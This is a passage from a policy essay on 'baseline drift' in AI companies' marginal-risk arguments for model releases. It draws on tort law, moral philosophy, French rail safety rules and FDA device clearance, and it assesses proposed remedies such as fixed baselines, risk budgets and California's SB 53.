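Defenders of moving baselines can point out that a fixed limit sometimes blocks a model that adds no risk. Suppose the eleventh model in the first example, at 7.43 times the starting risk, is already available with open weights, and another developer wants to release an exact equivalent. The regulator with the fixed limit would refuse, because 7.43 is far above 2. The refusal would deprive people of a useful product, and attackers would use the model they already had.

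The Frontier Model Forum adds two practical objections to fixed standards. Threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a baseline from 2023 gradually becomes inaccurate. And a developer that keeps to a fixed standard while others don't may fall behind, or be unable to sustain the standard without industry-wide or international rules.

These are good reasons for one company not to adopt a fixed limit alone after many risky models are already out, but much weaker reasons for all companies not to adopt one early. In the example, a fixed limit that applied to everyone would have stopped the fourth model, and the eleventh would never have become the baseline. Although refusing the last release achieves little, the series of releases may still have been unacceptable.

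The total risk is also important to know when a developer's own release adds nothing to it. With risk at 7.43 times its starting level, a government might want to restrict access to laboratory materials or spend far more on defences. A report that gave only the latest increase, which is zero, would not prompt either response.

### Defences can improve too

The example assumes that only new models change the risk. In practice, defenders adapt, which is why Kapoor and colleagues include defenders' responses when assessing marginal risk.

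Suppose defenders reduce the risk by some percentage between each release and the next.

| Reduction by defenders after each release | Net change per release | Risk after twelve releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +20% | 8.9 |
| 10% | +8% | 2.5 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 20% | −4% | 0.6 |

Drift is therefore not inevitable. If defenders remove slightly more than a sixth of the risk with each release, the risk falls despite twelve more dangerous models. If they remove a tenth, it still rises, but much more slowly.

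Cybersecurity offers some support for this optimism. Bengio and colleagues mention Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that helps researchers find unknown software flaws. It reportedly foiled attempts to exploit one in 2025. AI can also help convert old, vulnerable code into safer forms. When a company fixes a flaw, it removes it for every attacker, including those with much better models.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that physical defences against biological weapons are slower and more expensive than software patches. These defences include stockpiling vaccines and checking synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The same rate of AI progress could therefore pose a tolerable cyber risk but a dangerous biological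 one.

Bengio and colleagues also found little concrete evidence that most societal resilience measures are effective against AI-related threats. Such measures benefit everyone a little, so individual companies have weak incentives to pay for them. Tools for finding software flaws help attackers as well as defenders.

Some open-weight developers now build this reply into their release policies. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes judging both whether a model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready for it. The company, which released the open-weight Inkling models, wants developers to choose the most open option the evidence supports while defenders prepare. This is better than assuming defences will keep up, but someone still has to decide what "ready" means before the release, and an open-weight developer has a commercial interest in concluding that the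 ecosystem is ready.

Defences might improve, which is a strong objection to predictions that risk must compound, but not to tracking total risk. A regulator that measured total risk would account for all of the defenders' work. A rule based only on how much better novices do than they did with the tools of 2021 would leave out most of that work, because a better vaccine doesn't make novices worse at laboratory tasks.

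### People accept more risk from useful technology

Societies don't usually limit a technology to the danger it posed at the start. As more people bought cars, total road deaths rose for decades in many countries, and most people accepted this because cars were useful. Capping road deaths at the number caused by the first few cars would have prevented a great deal of good. Similarly, a model with 8.9 times the starting risk might be worth having if its benefits had grown even faster, or if the starting risk had been tiny.

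The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to be able to revise their thresholds as society's tolerance for AI risk changes. I find this reasonable in principle, but people express tolerance by looking at the harm and deciding to live with it. They could count road deaths and demand seat belts, but they may not see an increase in the chance of a pandemic until the pandemic happens. If each developer asks only whether its own model adds much, no one asks the public about the total risk. The Forum itself says that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires public discussion and shouldn't be left to developers.

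### What has happened to the best open models

Open-weight models provide the clearest evidence of a moving baseline, because nobody can withdraw them. The best of them improved quickly in 2026, in the simulated network attack and in Moonshot's test of how well models exploit software flaws. On Moonshot's test, an assessor would find an increase of almost 48 points when comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with its predecessor, but a decrease of almost 5 when comparing it with DeepSeek's open model. The baseline can even move during a single assessment, as it did while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss.

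These results show that the capabilities available to everyone have increased and that a developer using a moving baseline can make a large advance look small, but not that comparative arguments caused the increase. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so it may have released the model without such an argument. To show causation, a critic would need to find a model that a comparative rule allowed but a fixed limit would have blocked. OpenAI's gpt-oss doesn't qualify, because OpenAI also judged it to be below a fixed capability threshold.

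Kimi K3.1 Pro is the closest example, because it could improve greatly on its predecessor and still stay within the range of freely available models. But Moonshot did not publish a fixed limit, so no one can say whether such a limit would have stopped the release. If the company had not compared the model with freely available ones, it might have released a more dangerous version.

Greater capability also doesn't necessarily mean greater risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much counterfactual risk open models will pose compared with closed ones. Higher scores on hacking tests are a reason to expect more harm, but defenders can use the same models.

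### Whether developers repeat the claim

A better test would be to look for one developer that reported a small uplift for each successive model while the total grew. Google compared Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 2.0, but one comparison cannot establish a trend, and Google also compared Gemini 2.5 with open-source search.

Anthropic has published a longer set of results from its virus protocol trials, but they are too noisy to show steady drift. Anthropic also judged the results against a fixed target, so a dangerous model could not look acceptable just because it was only a small improvement over the last one.

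Some evidence, however, suggests that companies do not let every small increase pass. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. At least for these hosted models, increases in capability led to more protection, which is how the policies are supposed to work.

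Still, the lack of a clear series of small-uplift claims is only weak evidence against drift, because few evaluations make the systematic comparisons that the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for. Developers also change their tests and control groups between releases, so nobody can simply add up the published increases.

### What has happened to the rules

The companies' policies did drift towards comparison between 2023 and 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all adopted broad competitor clauses.

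DeepMind then changed its wording during 2025. In February, it could adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", according to Frontier Model Forum. By September, the policy quoted by Williams and colleagues instead made the comparison with publicly available models that had weaker security. The earlier wording relied on a weak safety argument, that a lack of demonstrated harm was a sign the capability was tolerable. The later wording lets DeepMind make a counterfactual-availability argument, that protecting the capability would achieve little even if similar models had already caused harm.

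*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered DeepMind's score for defining its risk tolerance, partly because the September version of its framework formally allows comparisons with competitors to justify deployment. It also found that the new version had replaced specific commitments on monitoring released models with a generic one. The revision did not loosen the framework in every respect, since DeepMind also removed its statement that adopting the protocols might depend on others adopting them.

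The changes since then are mixed. Meta dropped its "uniquely enable" test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a competitor clause, but its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, does not. Anthropic no longer commits to meeting its industry-wide standard if others don't, but it now has to disclose more when it relies on marginal risk. OpenAI still uses 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic still gives 2023 as its example. Because these policies are voluntary, either company could change the year in its next revision.

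All of this is evidence about what companies allow themselves to do. No company has announced that it lowered a safeguard because of a competitor, so a race to the bottom among the leading developers remains a prediction. The release of GLM-5.2, a capable open model with weak safeguards, was a mild test of that prediction, and OpenAI still introduced stricter safeguards in August 2026. This is only one case, and the closed developers may not have considered GLM-5.2 capable enough to affect their own safeguards.

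### Whether total risk has risen

Total harm is the hardest part to establish. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks, and SaferAI estimated higher risk for most of the types of cyberattack it modelled. AI has therefore probably added to cyber risk, but this evidence doesn't show by how much, or how much of the increase came from releases that developers defended as marginal. For biological weapons, a rise in total risk is still a prediction based mainly on what models can do in tests.

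Better records would help settle the question for cyberattacks, where losses are frequent enough to count. They would help much less with rare catastrophes, because the chance of one could double without any visible change for years. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed. Baseline drift makes waiting riskier, because by the time the total risk is clearly too high, many of the models that raised it may be open-weight and impossible to recall.

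## When the harm would have happened anyway: law, ethics and other industries

A developer who argues that a release changes little often also assumes that it is not responsible for harm that others would have enabled anyway. Courts and philosophers have long dealt with this excuse, and regulators in other industries have had to decide when "no worse than what we already have" is good enough.

### Two causes, each sufficient

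Two equally dangerous models could both pass Meta's old "uniquely enable" test, because an attacker with one would not need the other. Any calculation of marginal risk has the same problem. Suppose a group could kill 100 people with either of two companies' models, and no more than 100 with both. Without either model, it could kill nobody. Each model then has a marginal risk of zero, because the group could kill the same number of people with the other.

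The subtraction correctly shows what would change if one company acted alone. But it is a poor measure of each company's responsibility for the harm, because it assigns zero to both companies when the total harm is 100.

Counting the models in order of release makes the attributed deaths add up correctly, but it assigns all 100 to whichever company released first, even if only by a day. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging the deaths each model adds across every possible order of release.

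| Order of arrival | Deaths added by A | Deaths added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 100 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

If v stands for the expected deaths when a given set of models is available, A's share is

½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)] = ½(100 − 0) + ½(100 − 100) = 50

The shares always sum to the total, even when the models make each other more dangerous. If attackers with access to both models would kill 120 people, withdrawing either one would save only 20, but each model's share would be 60.

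A share of 50 does not mean that withdrawing the model would save 50 people. The shares also shrink as competitors arrive. With ten equivalent models, each share is 10, so a company could still point to its rivals to make its own part look small. If the ten models differ, someone would have to estimate the harm from each of the 1,024 possible combinations. The Shapley value is therefore more useful for dividing compensation, or the cost of defences, than for deciding whether to release a model.

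### How courts treat the excuse

Courts usually decide causation with the "but for" test, under which a defendant caused the harm only if it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. When two wrongdoers each do enough to cause the harm alone, this test lets both off.

In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with a second fire of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still held the railway liable for the whole loss, because otherwise each of two wrongdoers could escape liability by blaming the other and the victim would get nothing. The railway could have had a defence if it had proved that the other fire was natural or much larger.

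That possible defence matters for the choice of baseline. A textbook that anyone can read is a little like a natural fire, since nobody did wrong by publishing it, while a rival's carelessly released model is more like a second negligent fire. A developer might therefore have a better legal excuse if its model adds little to what is in libraries than if it adds little to what a reckless competitor offers.

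Williams and colleagues use an asbestos example to apply similar reasoning to AI companies. A worker has jobs at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that its own precautions would have made no difference, and even precautions at three of the mines would not have prevented the disease. Some courts would still hold liable every operator that failed to take precautions.

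*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) is the best-known case about workers whom several employers had negligently exposed to asbestos. Scientists could not tell whose fibres had caused the disease, so no worker could pass the "but for" test against any one employer. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk.

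In *Fairchild*, nobody knew which exposure had done the damage, whereas in the example everyone knows that four of the exposures would have been enough without the fifth. For AI, *Fairchild* is the closer parallel when an attacker used several models and nobody can tell which one mattered, while *Kingston* is closer when each model would clearly have been enough on its own.

Judges and legislators have also disagreed about how much each defendant should pay. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, allowing a victim to recover full damages from any one of the employers.

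### How far the legal analogy reaches

Both fires reached the property, and all five mines exposed the worker, but a model that the attacker never used played no part in the attack. These cases therefore give little reason to hold a company liable if the attacker used only a rival's model. For the same reason, if the attacker used the company's own model, it is a weak defence that the rival's would have worked too.

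Courts sometimes reduce damages when the harm was about to happen anyway. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy falling from a bridge grabbed a company's wires and was electrocuted. The New Hampshire Supreme Court reasoned that the damages should be small if the fall would have killed him. But the fall was not another company's fault, so the case gives little support to a developer who argues that a careless competitor would have caused the same harm.

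The larger gap in the analogy is that the mines harmed their own workers directly, whereas an AI developer supplies a tool that a stranger deliberately misuses. Courts are often reluctant to hold suppliers liable for other people's crimes. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the developer owed the victim a duty of care and breached it.

Williams and colleagues leave a full legal analysis to others, but they consider liability more plausible in two situations. In the first, several models contribute to harming a single person, for example by producing sexual images of them without consent. In the second, a company recognises a risk, adds safeguards, and later weakens them because a competitor has weaker ones. That company could hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. The cases therefore make "it would have happened anyway" an unreliable defence, but they don't show that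 an AI company would lose.

### Glover's weapons scientist

The excuse is the title of a 1975 paper by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (published in Polish as Glover, 2003). The paper discusses a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, truthfully, that someone else would otherwise take the job. A contract killer or a gas chamber guard could say the same. Most people reject the excuse in those cases, but it is hard to explain why if only consequences make acts right or wrong.

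Glover separates acts that make a tiny difference from acts that make none. In his example of the first, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They return a week later but feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet all the lunches are gone. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch.

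This is a good reply to a developer whose model adds too little for a trial to detect. If many models each raise attackers' chances slightly, each adds a fraction of the harm. But it doesn't answer the availability argument, because Glover applies the principle only to harms that come in degrees. He contrasts these with an election, where an extra vote for a candidate who is already winning doesn't change the result. A second model that gives the same attackers the same help is more like the extra vote.

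Glover does not think it helps to ask "What if everyone did that?" about acts that seem to make no difference at all. Fully described, such an act might be taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone did that, the results would usually be no worse.

He finds it more useful to look for side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do useful research instead, may influence colleagues, and can campaign against such weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects can also grow, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. An AI company that keeps its safeguards might similarly make it easier for others to keep theirs.

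Side effects don't always favour refusing. Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to take the job, unlike someone such as the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whose refusal could have had a large influence. The leading AI companies are much closer to Russell, because competitors and governments watch what they do.

Glover also considers a principle he takes from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world but not through me. He admires people who live by it but does not think it should always decide what to do, because other people may suffer so that one person can avoid doing wrong. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, summarises his conclusion as being that an act that makes no difference is not wrong, but that acts that seem to make no difference often do make one.

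One objection is that people would abuse this reasoning if everyone adopted it, because they tend to favour their own interests. Part of Glover's answer is that a morality can consistently require its followers to practise it in secret. This answer won't help an AI company, which has to defend its safety case to other people, who have good reason to worry about bias because the company profits from the release.

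### Parfit on harm that people do together

The British philosopher Parfit (1984) gives a different answer in *Reasons and Persons*. In his simplest case, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter made any difference, given what the other did. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He proposes that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

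The group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The victim would also have lived if both shooters and a stranger had acted differently, but the stranger is not responsible, because the two shooters could have prevented the death by themselves.

Under this definition, blame can depend on whether a second release would have happened without the first. Parfit imagines that X gives someone a fatal poison, and that Y kills the victim painlessly before the poison takes effect. If Y would have killed the victim anyway, both belong to the group. In another version, Y acts only because the victim is already doomed and the killing will save someone else's life. X alone is to blame in that case, because Y would not have killed anyone without the poison.

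A developer has an excuse like Y's in the second version if it publishes a useful model only because an equivalent is already public, but not if it had planned the launch all along. If each of two developers would hold back as long as the other did, neither can say that its own restraint would be pointless.

Parfit adds that doing the best one can alone may not be enough. Someone who could have persuaded their group to do better ought to have done so. On this view, a company that continues because its rivals would anyway should at least try hard to get an agreement or a law that binds all of them.

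He also warns against ignoring tiny chances when the stakes are high or people run the risk very often. His example is a nuclear reactor in which each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe. If 100 reactors had 1,000 such components each, a catastrophe would happen about every ten days. A marginal risk that is too small to matter in one release can therefore matter a great deal when it is accepted as a general policy.

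### The consequentialist reply

Defenders of comparative arguments can reply that a developer deciding what to do should care about the difference it makes. Parfit largely agrees. In another of his examples, 100 miners will drown unless four people stand on a platform that raises a lift. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people elsewhere. That person should save the ten, who would otherwise die, because the other four are enough to save the miners. Dividing the credit equally would wrongly favor joining the four, because each of the five rescuers would be credited with saving 20 lives.

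The Shapley value would also credit each rescuer with 20 lives, so following it would lead to the same bad decision. It can undercount a rescuer's contribution too. If there are only four rescuers, each gets credit for 25 lives, although all 100 miners die if one of them leaves to save 50 people elsewhere.

A company whose safeguard stops nobody is in the fifth rescuer's position, and should spend the money where it will do more good. I think this reply is right about what the company should do, but it doesn't establish the premise about responsibility. Two developers can each be right that withdrawing alone would now save nobody, and still be responsible for having created the danger together. A consequentialist has a reason to hold both liable, because if courts excused both, neither would have had much incentive to be careful.

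### The European rail principle

European rail engineers also justify new systems by comparison, but under much stricter rules. The GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Global Railway Review describes it as one of several ways to show that a risk is acceptable. If engineers have no suitable comparison, they can estimate the risk explicitly.

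A French decree of 2017 applies a version of the principle to trams and metros. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French agency for the safety of such systems, sets conditions for the reference system:

- It must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect.
- It must be comparable in function and operating conditions, so a metro needs a metro as its reference.
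- The project team must identify every gap between today's standards and those behind the reference system, and then close or justify each one.
- The state's safety inspectors must accept it.

The guide does not allow a new system to open just because it is equivalent to an unsatisfactory one, and it prefers reference systems that entered service recently. These rules should raise standards over time, because a good new system can become the minimum for the next one and technical standards also improve. This is an inference from the rules, since the guide gives no accident figures.

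STRMTG also excludes the argument that even a mediocre tram saves lives by taking people out of cars, on the ground that accepting it would inevitably lower the level of safety. A similar restriction would be useful for AI, because an AI company makes much the same argument when it justifies weak safeguards by saying that its users would otherwise turn to something worse.

The guide also forbids a project team from offsetting a higher risk of derailments or collisions with fewer accidents to individual pedestrians. This is stricter than the general risk-management principle of "globally at least equivalent", which can allow one risk to get worse if others improve enough, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. A comparable rule for AI would stop a developer from using a reduction in online fraud to justify a higher risk of a pandemic.

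France has extended the principle to self-driving vehicles. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) covers automated road transport of passengers and goods. If no comparable system exists, the operator can establish the level of safety with a specific study instead.

GAMAB does not limit the total number of accidents. If a city with one tram line opens nine more that are equally safe and busy, it should expect about ten times as many accidents. Someone still has to monitor the overall safety record. EPSF's *Fiche de position stratégique* (2025), a position paper from the French rail safety authority and industry bodies, reports that the European Commission was finalising a common method for assessing the safety levels of rail operators.

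### Medical devices and predicate creep

Nearly all medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already authorised, called the predicate. Under the stricter route for high-risk devices, the manufacturer must instead provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

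A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so small changes can add up until a new device differs greatly from any that was thoroughly tested. Critics call this "predicate creep", or "device creep" in Medtech Insight's *Recall Chances Higher For 510(k) Devices With Recalled Predicates, Studies Show*. In a hypothetical chain where each new device performs 97% as well as its predicate, the twentieth new device would perform only about 54% as well as the original.

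The main study of the problem is *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), led by Kushal Kadakia of Harvard. It examined 156 devices with Class I recalls, the FDA's most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of these devices, 56 of which (44%) had used a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Devices with such predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a later Class I recall (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4).

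A companion study covered more than 35,000 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. According to Medical Xpress (2023), devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were about 81% more likely to be recalled than devices that cited none. Manufacturers did not have to disclose that a predicate was under recall.

These studies show an association, which is strong for the most serious recalls, but they don't show that the choice of predicate caused the failures. A critic quoted by RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory professionals, points out that a recall can follow from unforeseen circumstances or a later change to a product that was originally safe. Requiring direct proof of safety doesn't prevent all recalls either. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices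 approved over the previous decade had serious recalls. Those devices are inherently more dangerous, so the figure doesn't show that comparison with a predicate works just as well.

The FDA responded in September 2023 with draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (FDA, 2023). It recommends choosing predicates that were cleared using well-established methods, meet or exceed expectations for safety and performance, and have no unresolved safety problems from their use or design and no design-related recall. This would bring device clearance closer to the French rules, but the recommendations are not binding. The FDA later put the guidance on the "Under Construction List" in one of its agendas.

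### What makes a comparison raise or lower standards

Rail engineers and device manufacturers both claim that a new product or system is about as safe as an existing one. The two industries have very different rules about the existing one, and the competitor clauses in AI companies' policies are more permissive than either set of rules.

| | French trams and metros | US devices under 510(k) | Competitor clauses in AI policies |
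|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the baseline? | The project team, with the state's approval | The manufacturer, with FDA review | The AI company |
| Must it be a good example? | Yes | No, even a recalled device can qualify | No, a rival's weak safeguards trigger the clause |
| Who tracks the total? | Safety authorities, with a common EU method on the way | The FDA records recalls, and researchers had to link them to predicates | No outside body under the policies |

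The requirement for a good example would change AI policies most, because the competitor clauses would never apply if companies could compare themselves only with well-protected models.

Outside control of the baseline matters because a company could otherwise choose whichever comparison helps it. In American aviation, Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Williams and colleagues found one field, virus research, where people occasionally argue that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories operate under strict oversight, so an outsider can check the claim.

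AI developers could not simply copy the rail rules. A reference model with a two-year record in December 2026 would date from 2024 at the latest, and would be far less capable than a new one. By the logic of the French rules, the developer of a model with new dangerous abilities would have no valid reference and would have to assess the risk directly. A clean record is also weak evidence about rare catastrophes. If a model had a 1% chance each year of enabling a catastrophe, it would still have a 98% chance of enabling none in two years.

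## Rules that limit baseline drift

Most proposals for preventing baseline drift would still let developers compare their models with a baseline, but would restrict what can serve as one or require someone to track the total added risk. Each has drawbacks, and a determined developer could get around most of them.

### Fixing the baseline at a date

The simplest rule is to measure from a fixed year, as in OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Anthropic's 2023 example. If every developer used the same year, each result would include everything AI had added since then, so nobody would have to add up earlier increases.

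The rule can block a model that adds nothing to what is already public, and its baseline gets harder to reproduce every year.

Evaluators could avoid recreating old tools by linking a series of short comparisons, as statisticians do to measure inflation over decades. They would keep a copy of one open-weight model each year, test new models against the latest copy, and add the result to the uplift from earlier years. But each comparison adds error to the total. A trial with 100 people in each group can easily have a standard error of 5 percentage points. A chain of four such trials would have a standard error of 10 points, so the 95% interval would extend almost 20 points in each direction.

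A developer can also get around a fixed baseline date without changing it. In 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a 2023 baseline to assess a model before safeguards, but it could still reconsider which safeguards to require under its competitor clause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar combination of a fixed baseline and a competitor clause. To prevent drift, the fixed baseline has to apply both to assessing the model and to choosing its safeguards, and someone other than the developer has to control the date.

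### Reporting the total and the difference

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to state their baseline. A stronger rule would make them report both absolute and marginal risk. For a model that matched a dangerous open one, the report would show zero marginal risk but high absolute risk. A government could then see that it needed better defences and that blocking the release would achieve little.

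The absolute figure is difficult to estimate. Chen and colleagues developed their comparison method for cases where nobody can establish the right answers, and a rule that requires both figures gives up that advantage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that limits on risk can also encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A company could call both risks "low", or define absolute risk favourably. Anthropic's definition, for example, assumes that every other developer has practices like its own.

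Regulators could instead require the raw test results. If 1% of novices succeed without AI, 16% with the company's last model and 20% with the new one, readers can work out both the 4-point increase over the last model and the 19-point increase over no AI. These figures measure skill rather than risk, but they are harder to manipulate than a risk estimate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also recommends that developers report the limitations and uncertainty of every safety evaluation.

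Even a perfect report would not stop a release unless somebody had the power and the will to act on it.

### A cap on cumulative risk

Under a cap on the total risk that AI adds, each release leaves less room for the next. Suppose a government decides that AI may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and that existing models already add 0.6 points. Two companies each want to release a model that would add 0.3 points. Either release alone would stay under the cap, but both together would bring the total to 1.2 points.

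The government then has to choose between them. If the first company to apply gets the remaining allowance, companies will rush their applications. An auction would favour the richest company, and choosing the more useful model would require officials to judge how much each model would benefit society.

The account also can't be a simple sum of the companies' own figures. If the two models would help the same attackers with the same tasks, the second might add almost nothing, and both would fit within the budget. If attackers could combine the models, together they might add more than 0.6 points. Withdrawing a hosted model should free some of the budget it used, but the part used by an open-weight model would be gone permanently.

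The estimates are probably too imprecise for such an account. Anthropic's figures for novel weapons, for example, span a 400-fold range. A regulator could count the upper end of each company's range against the risk budget, which would give companies a reason to run better tests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests something similar for uplift trials, that the developer should collect a larger sample if the confidence interval overlaps the limit. But counting the upper end could use up the whole budget on models that add very little risk.

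*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends a more practical approach, using a limit on risk to help set limits on capability. A regulator would first decide how much harm is tolerable, then estimate how capable a model with given safeguards could be before it exceeded that level. Developers would mainly have to show that they met the capability limit, which is easier to test than a risk limit. American nuclear regulators already use risk limits in this indirect way to decide which safety measures are adequate. An AI regulator would still have to revise the capability limit as more models appeared, or total risk could grow even if every model complied.

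Individual companies can't keep the account, because they don't know enough about one another's models and benefit from underestimating the risk from their own. An industry body would have better information but the same conflict of interest. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers regulators the most legitimate choice, since setting a limit means weighing harms against benefits for society as a whole.

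Nuclear regulation is a precedent for numerical risk limits, but not for a shared risk budget. In Britain, the yearly risk of death that a nuclear plant poses to any one member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. These limits apply to each plant separately, so they don't cap the total risk as companies build more plants.

### Stricter rules for models nobody can recall

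*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, but not as the only comparison. For open-weight models, it says developers must not justify a release by comparing it with earlier open releases, because each release is permanent.

This rule would forbid the counterfactual-availability argument where it is otherwise strongest. The case for the rule is that developers will sometimes underestimate how much a release adds, and nobody can undo those mistakes. The drawback is that it would block some harmless releases by open-weight developers, while their closed competitors could keep making comparisons.

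Without the comparison, developers need some other limit. The paper suggests setting the limit for open models well below human expert level, for example halfway there. This leaves room for users to improve the model later, although "halfway" means little without a specified test and scale. The paper also recommends setting some limits without counting safeguards, because in February 2025 it described virtually all of them as unreliable. That advice still makes sense for open weights, but it is now less convincing for hosted models, whose developers can update their filters.

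In practice, a hosted model can't always be recalled. A thief could copy it, or another developer could train an open model on its answers. Companies are also reluctant to withdraw a popular product. A regulator that gave hosted models more freedom would therefore need to check their security and have the power to order a withdrawal.

### Comparing only with safe models

Another rule would let developers compare a new model only with one that already meets a safety standard, much as the French rail rules require a good reference system. This would prevent a reckless company's model from becoming the baseline for other developers.

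Someone has to certify the reference models, and developers need detailed information about those models to compare their own with them. Companies that already have certified models would find the comparison much easier than newcomers. Like a fixed date, the rule also leaves out dangerous models that attackers can use, so it may require safeguards that prevent little harm.

Developers could evade the rule by exploiting a loose definition of "similar". If a model counts as similar when it is up to 3% riskier than the one before it, the twentieth model could be about 75% riskier than the first. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to compare every new model with one that passed its own full assessment. Developers might also choose tests on which the two models happen to score the same, so the regulator should choose the tests.

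### A shared body to monitor the total

Williams and colleagues think gradual drift is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total risk. Such a body could collect results from every developer and look for dangers that no single company could see, such as two models with complementary skills. It could also compare companies' safeguards without publishing them.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests a lighter arrangement. Developers would commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards, publicly or privately, to make this possible. The commitment would discourage companies from undercutting one another, but it would weaken if standards fell across the industry.

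A government body needs enough expertise to do the job. When the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, came out, the experts who had led its drafting warned that nobody at the Commission's AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier. They recommended creating a unit to do this and supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

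Setting the baseline also requires some independence from the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that even cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. It objects that a proposed US federal framework would have CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, develop these methods later with the companies whose models it tests. Some cooperation is unavoidable because the companies have the models and much of the expertise, but if they help choose the tests, they can also influence the baseline.

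### California's baseline

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains an unusually clear rule about comparison. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with weapons that contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

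The definition excludes the risk from information that a model provides if the public can get it in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, such as the ones behind chatbots. The law therefore sets a kind of pre-AI baseline, under which a developer can point to a textbook or website as an existing source, but not to a rival's chatbot or an open-weight language model.

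The baseline has no cutoff date, so it includes new information, such as a laboratory manual that a university has just published, and doesn't become artificial the way a 2021 baseline does. But the web increasingly contains text that AI models wrote. If someone posts a chatbot's dangerous answer on a forum, a developer could argue that the forum is a source other than a foundation model. A court might reject this argument as contrary to the law's purpose, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

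The exclusion is also narrow, because it covers only information. A model that finds a mistake in a user's experiment gives help that no website offers in the same form. The requirement of a "substantially similar form" may also matter when a model assembles scattered facts into a usable plan, although developers could argue that each fact was public. A separate exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. Two equally dangerous models could both contribute materially, so this test avoids the main flaw in Meta's old "uniquely enable" test.

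SB 53 has much less effect on what a company does after it identifies a danger. Each large developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its safeguards. The law doesn't forbid a framework that lets the company weaken its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones, but the company must publish that clause. A company that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

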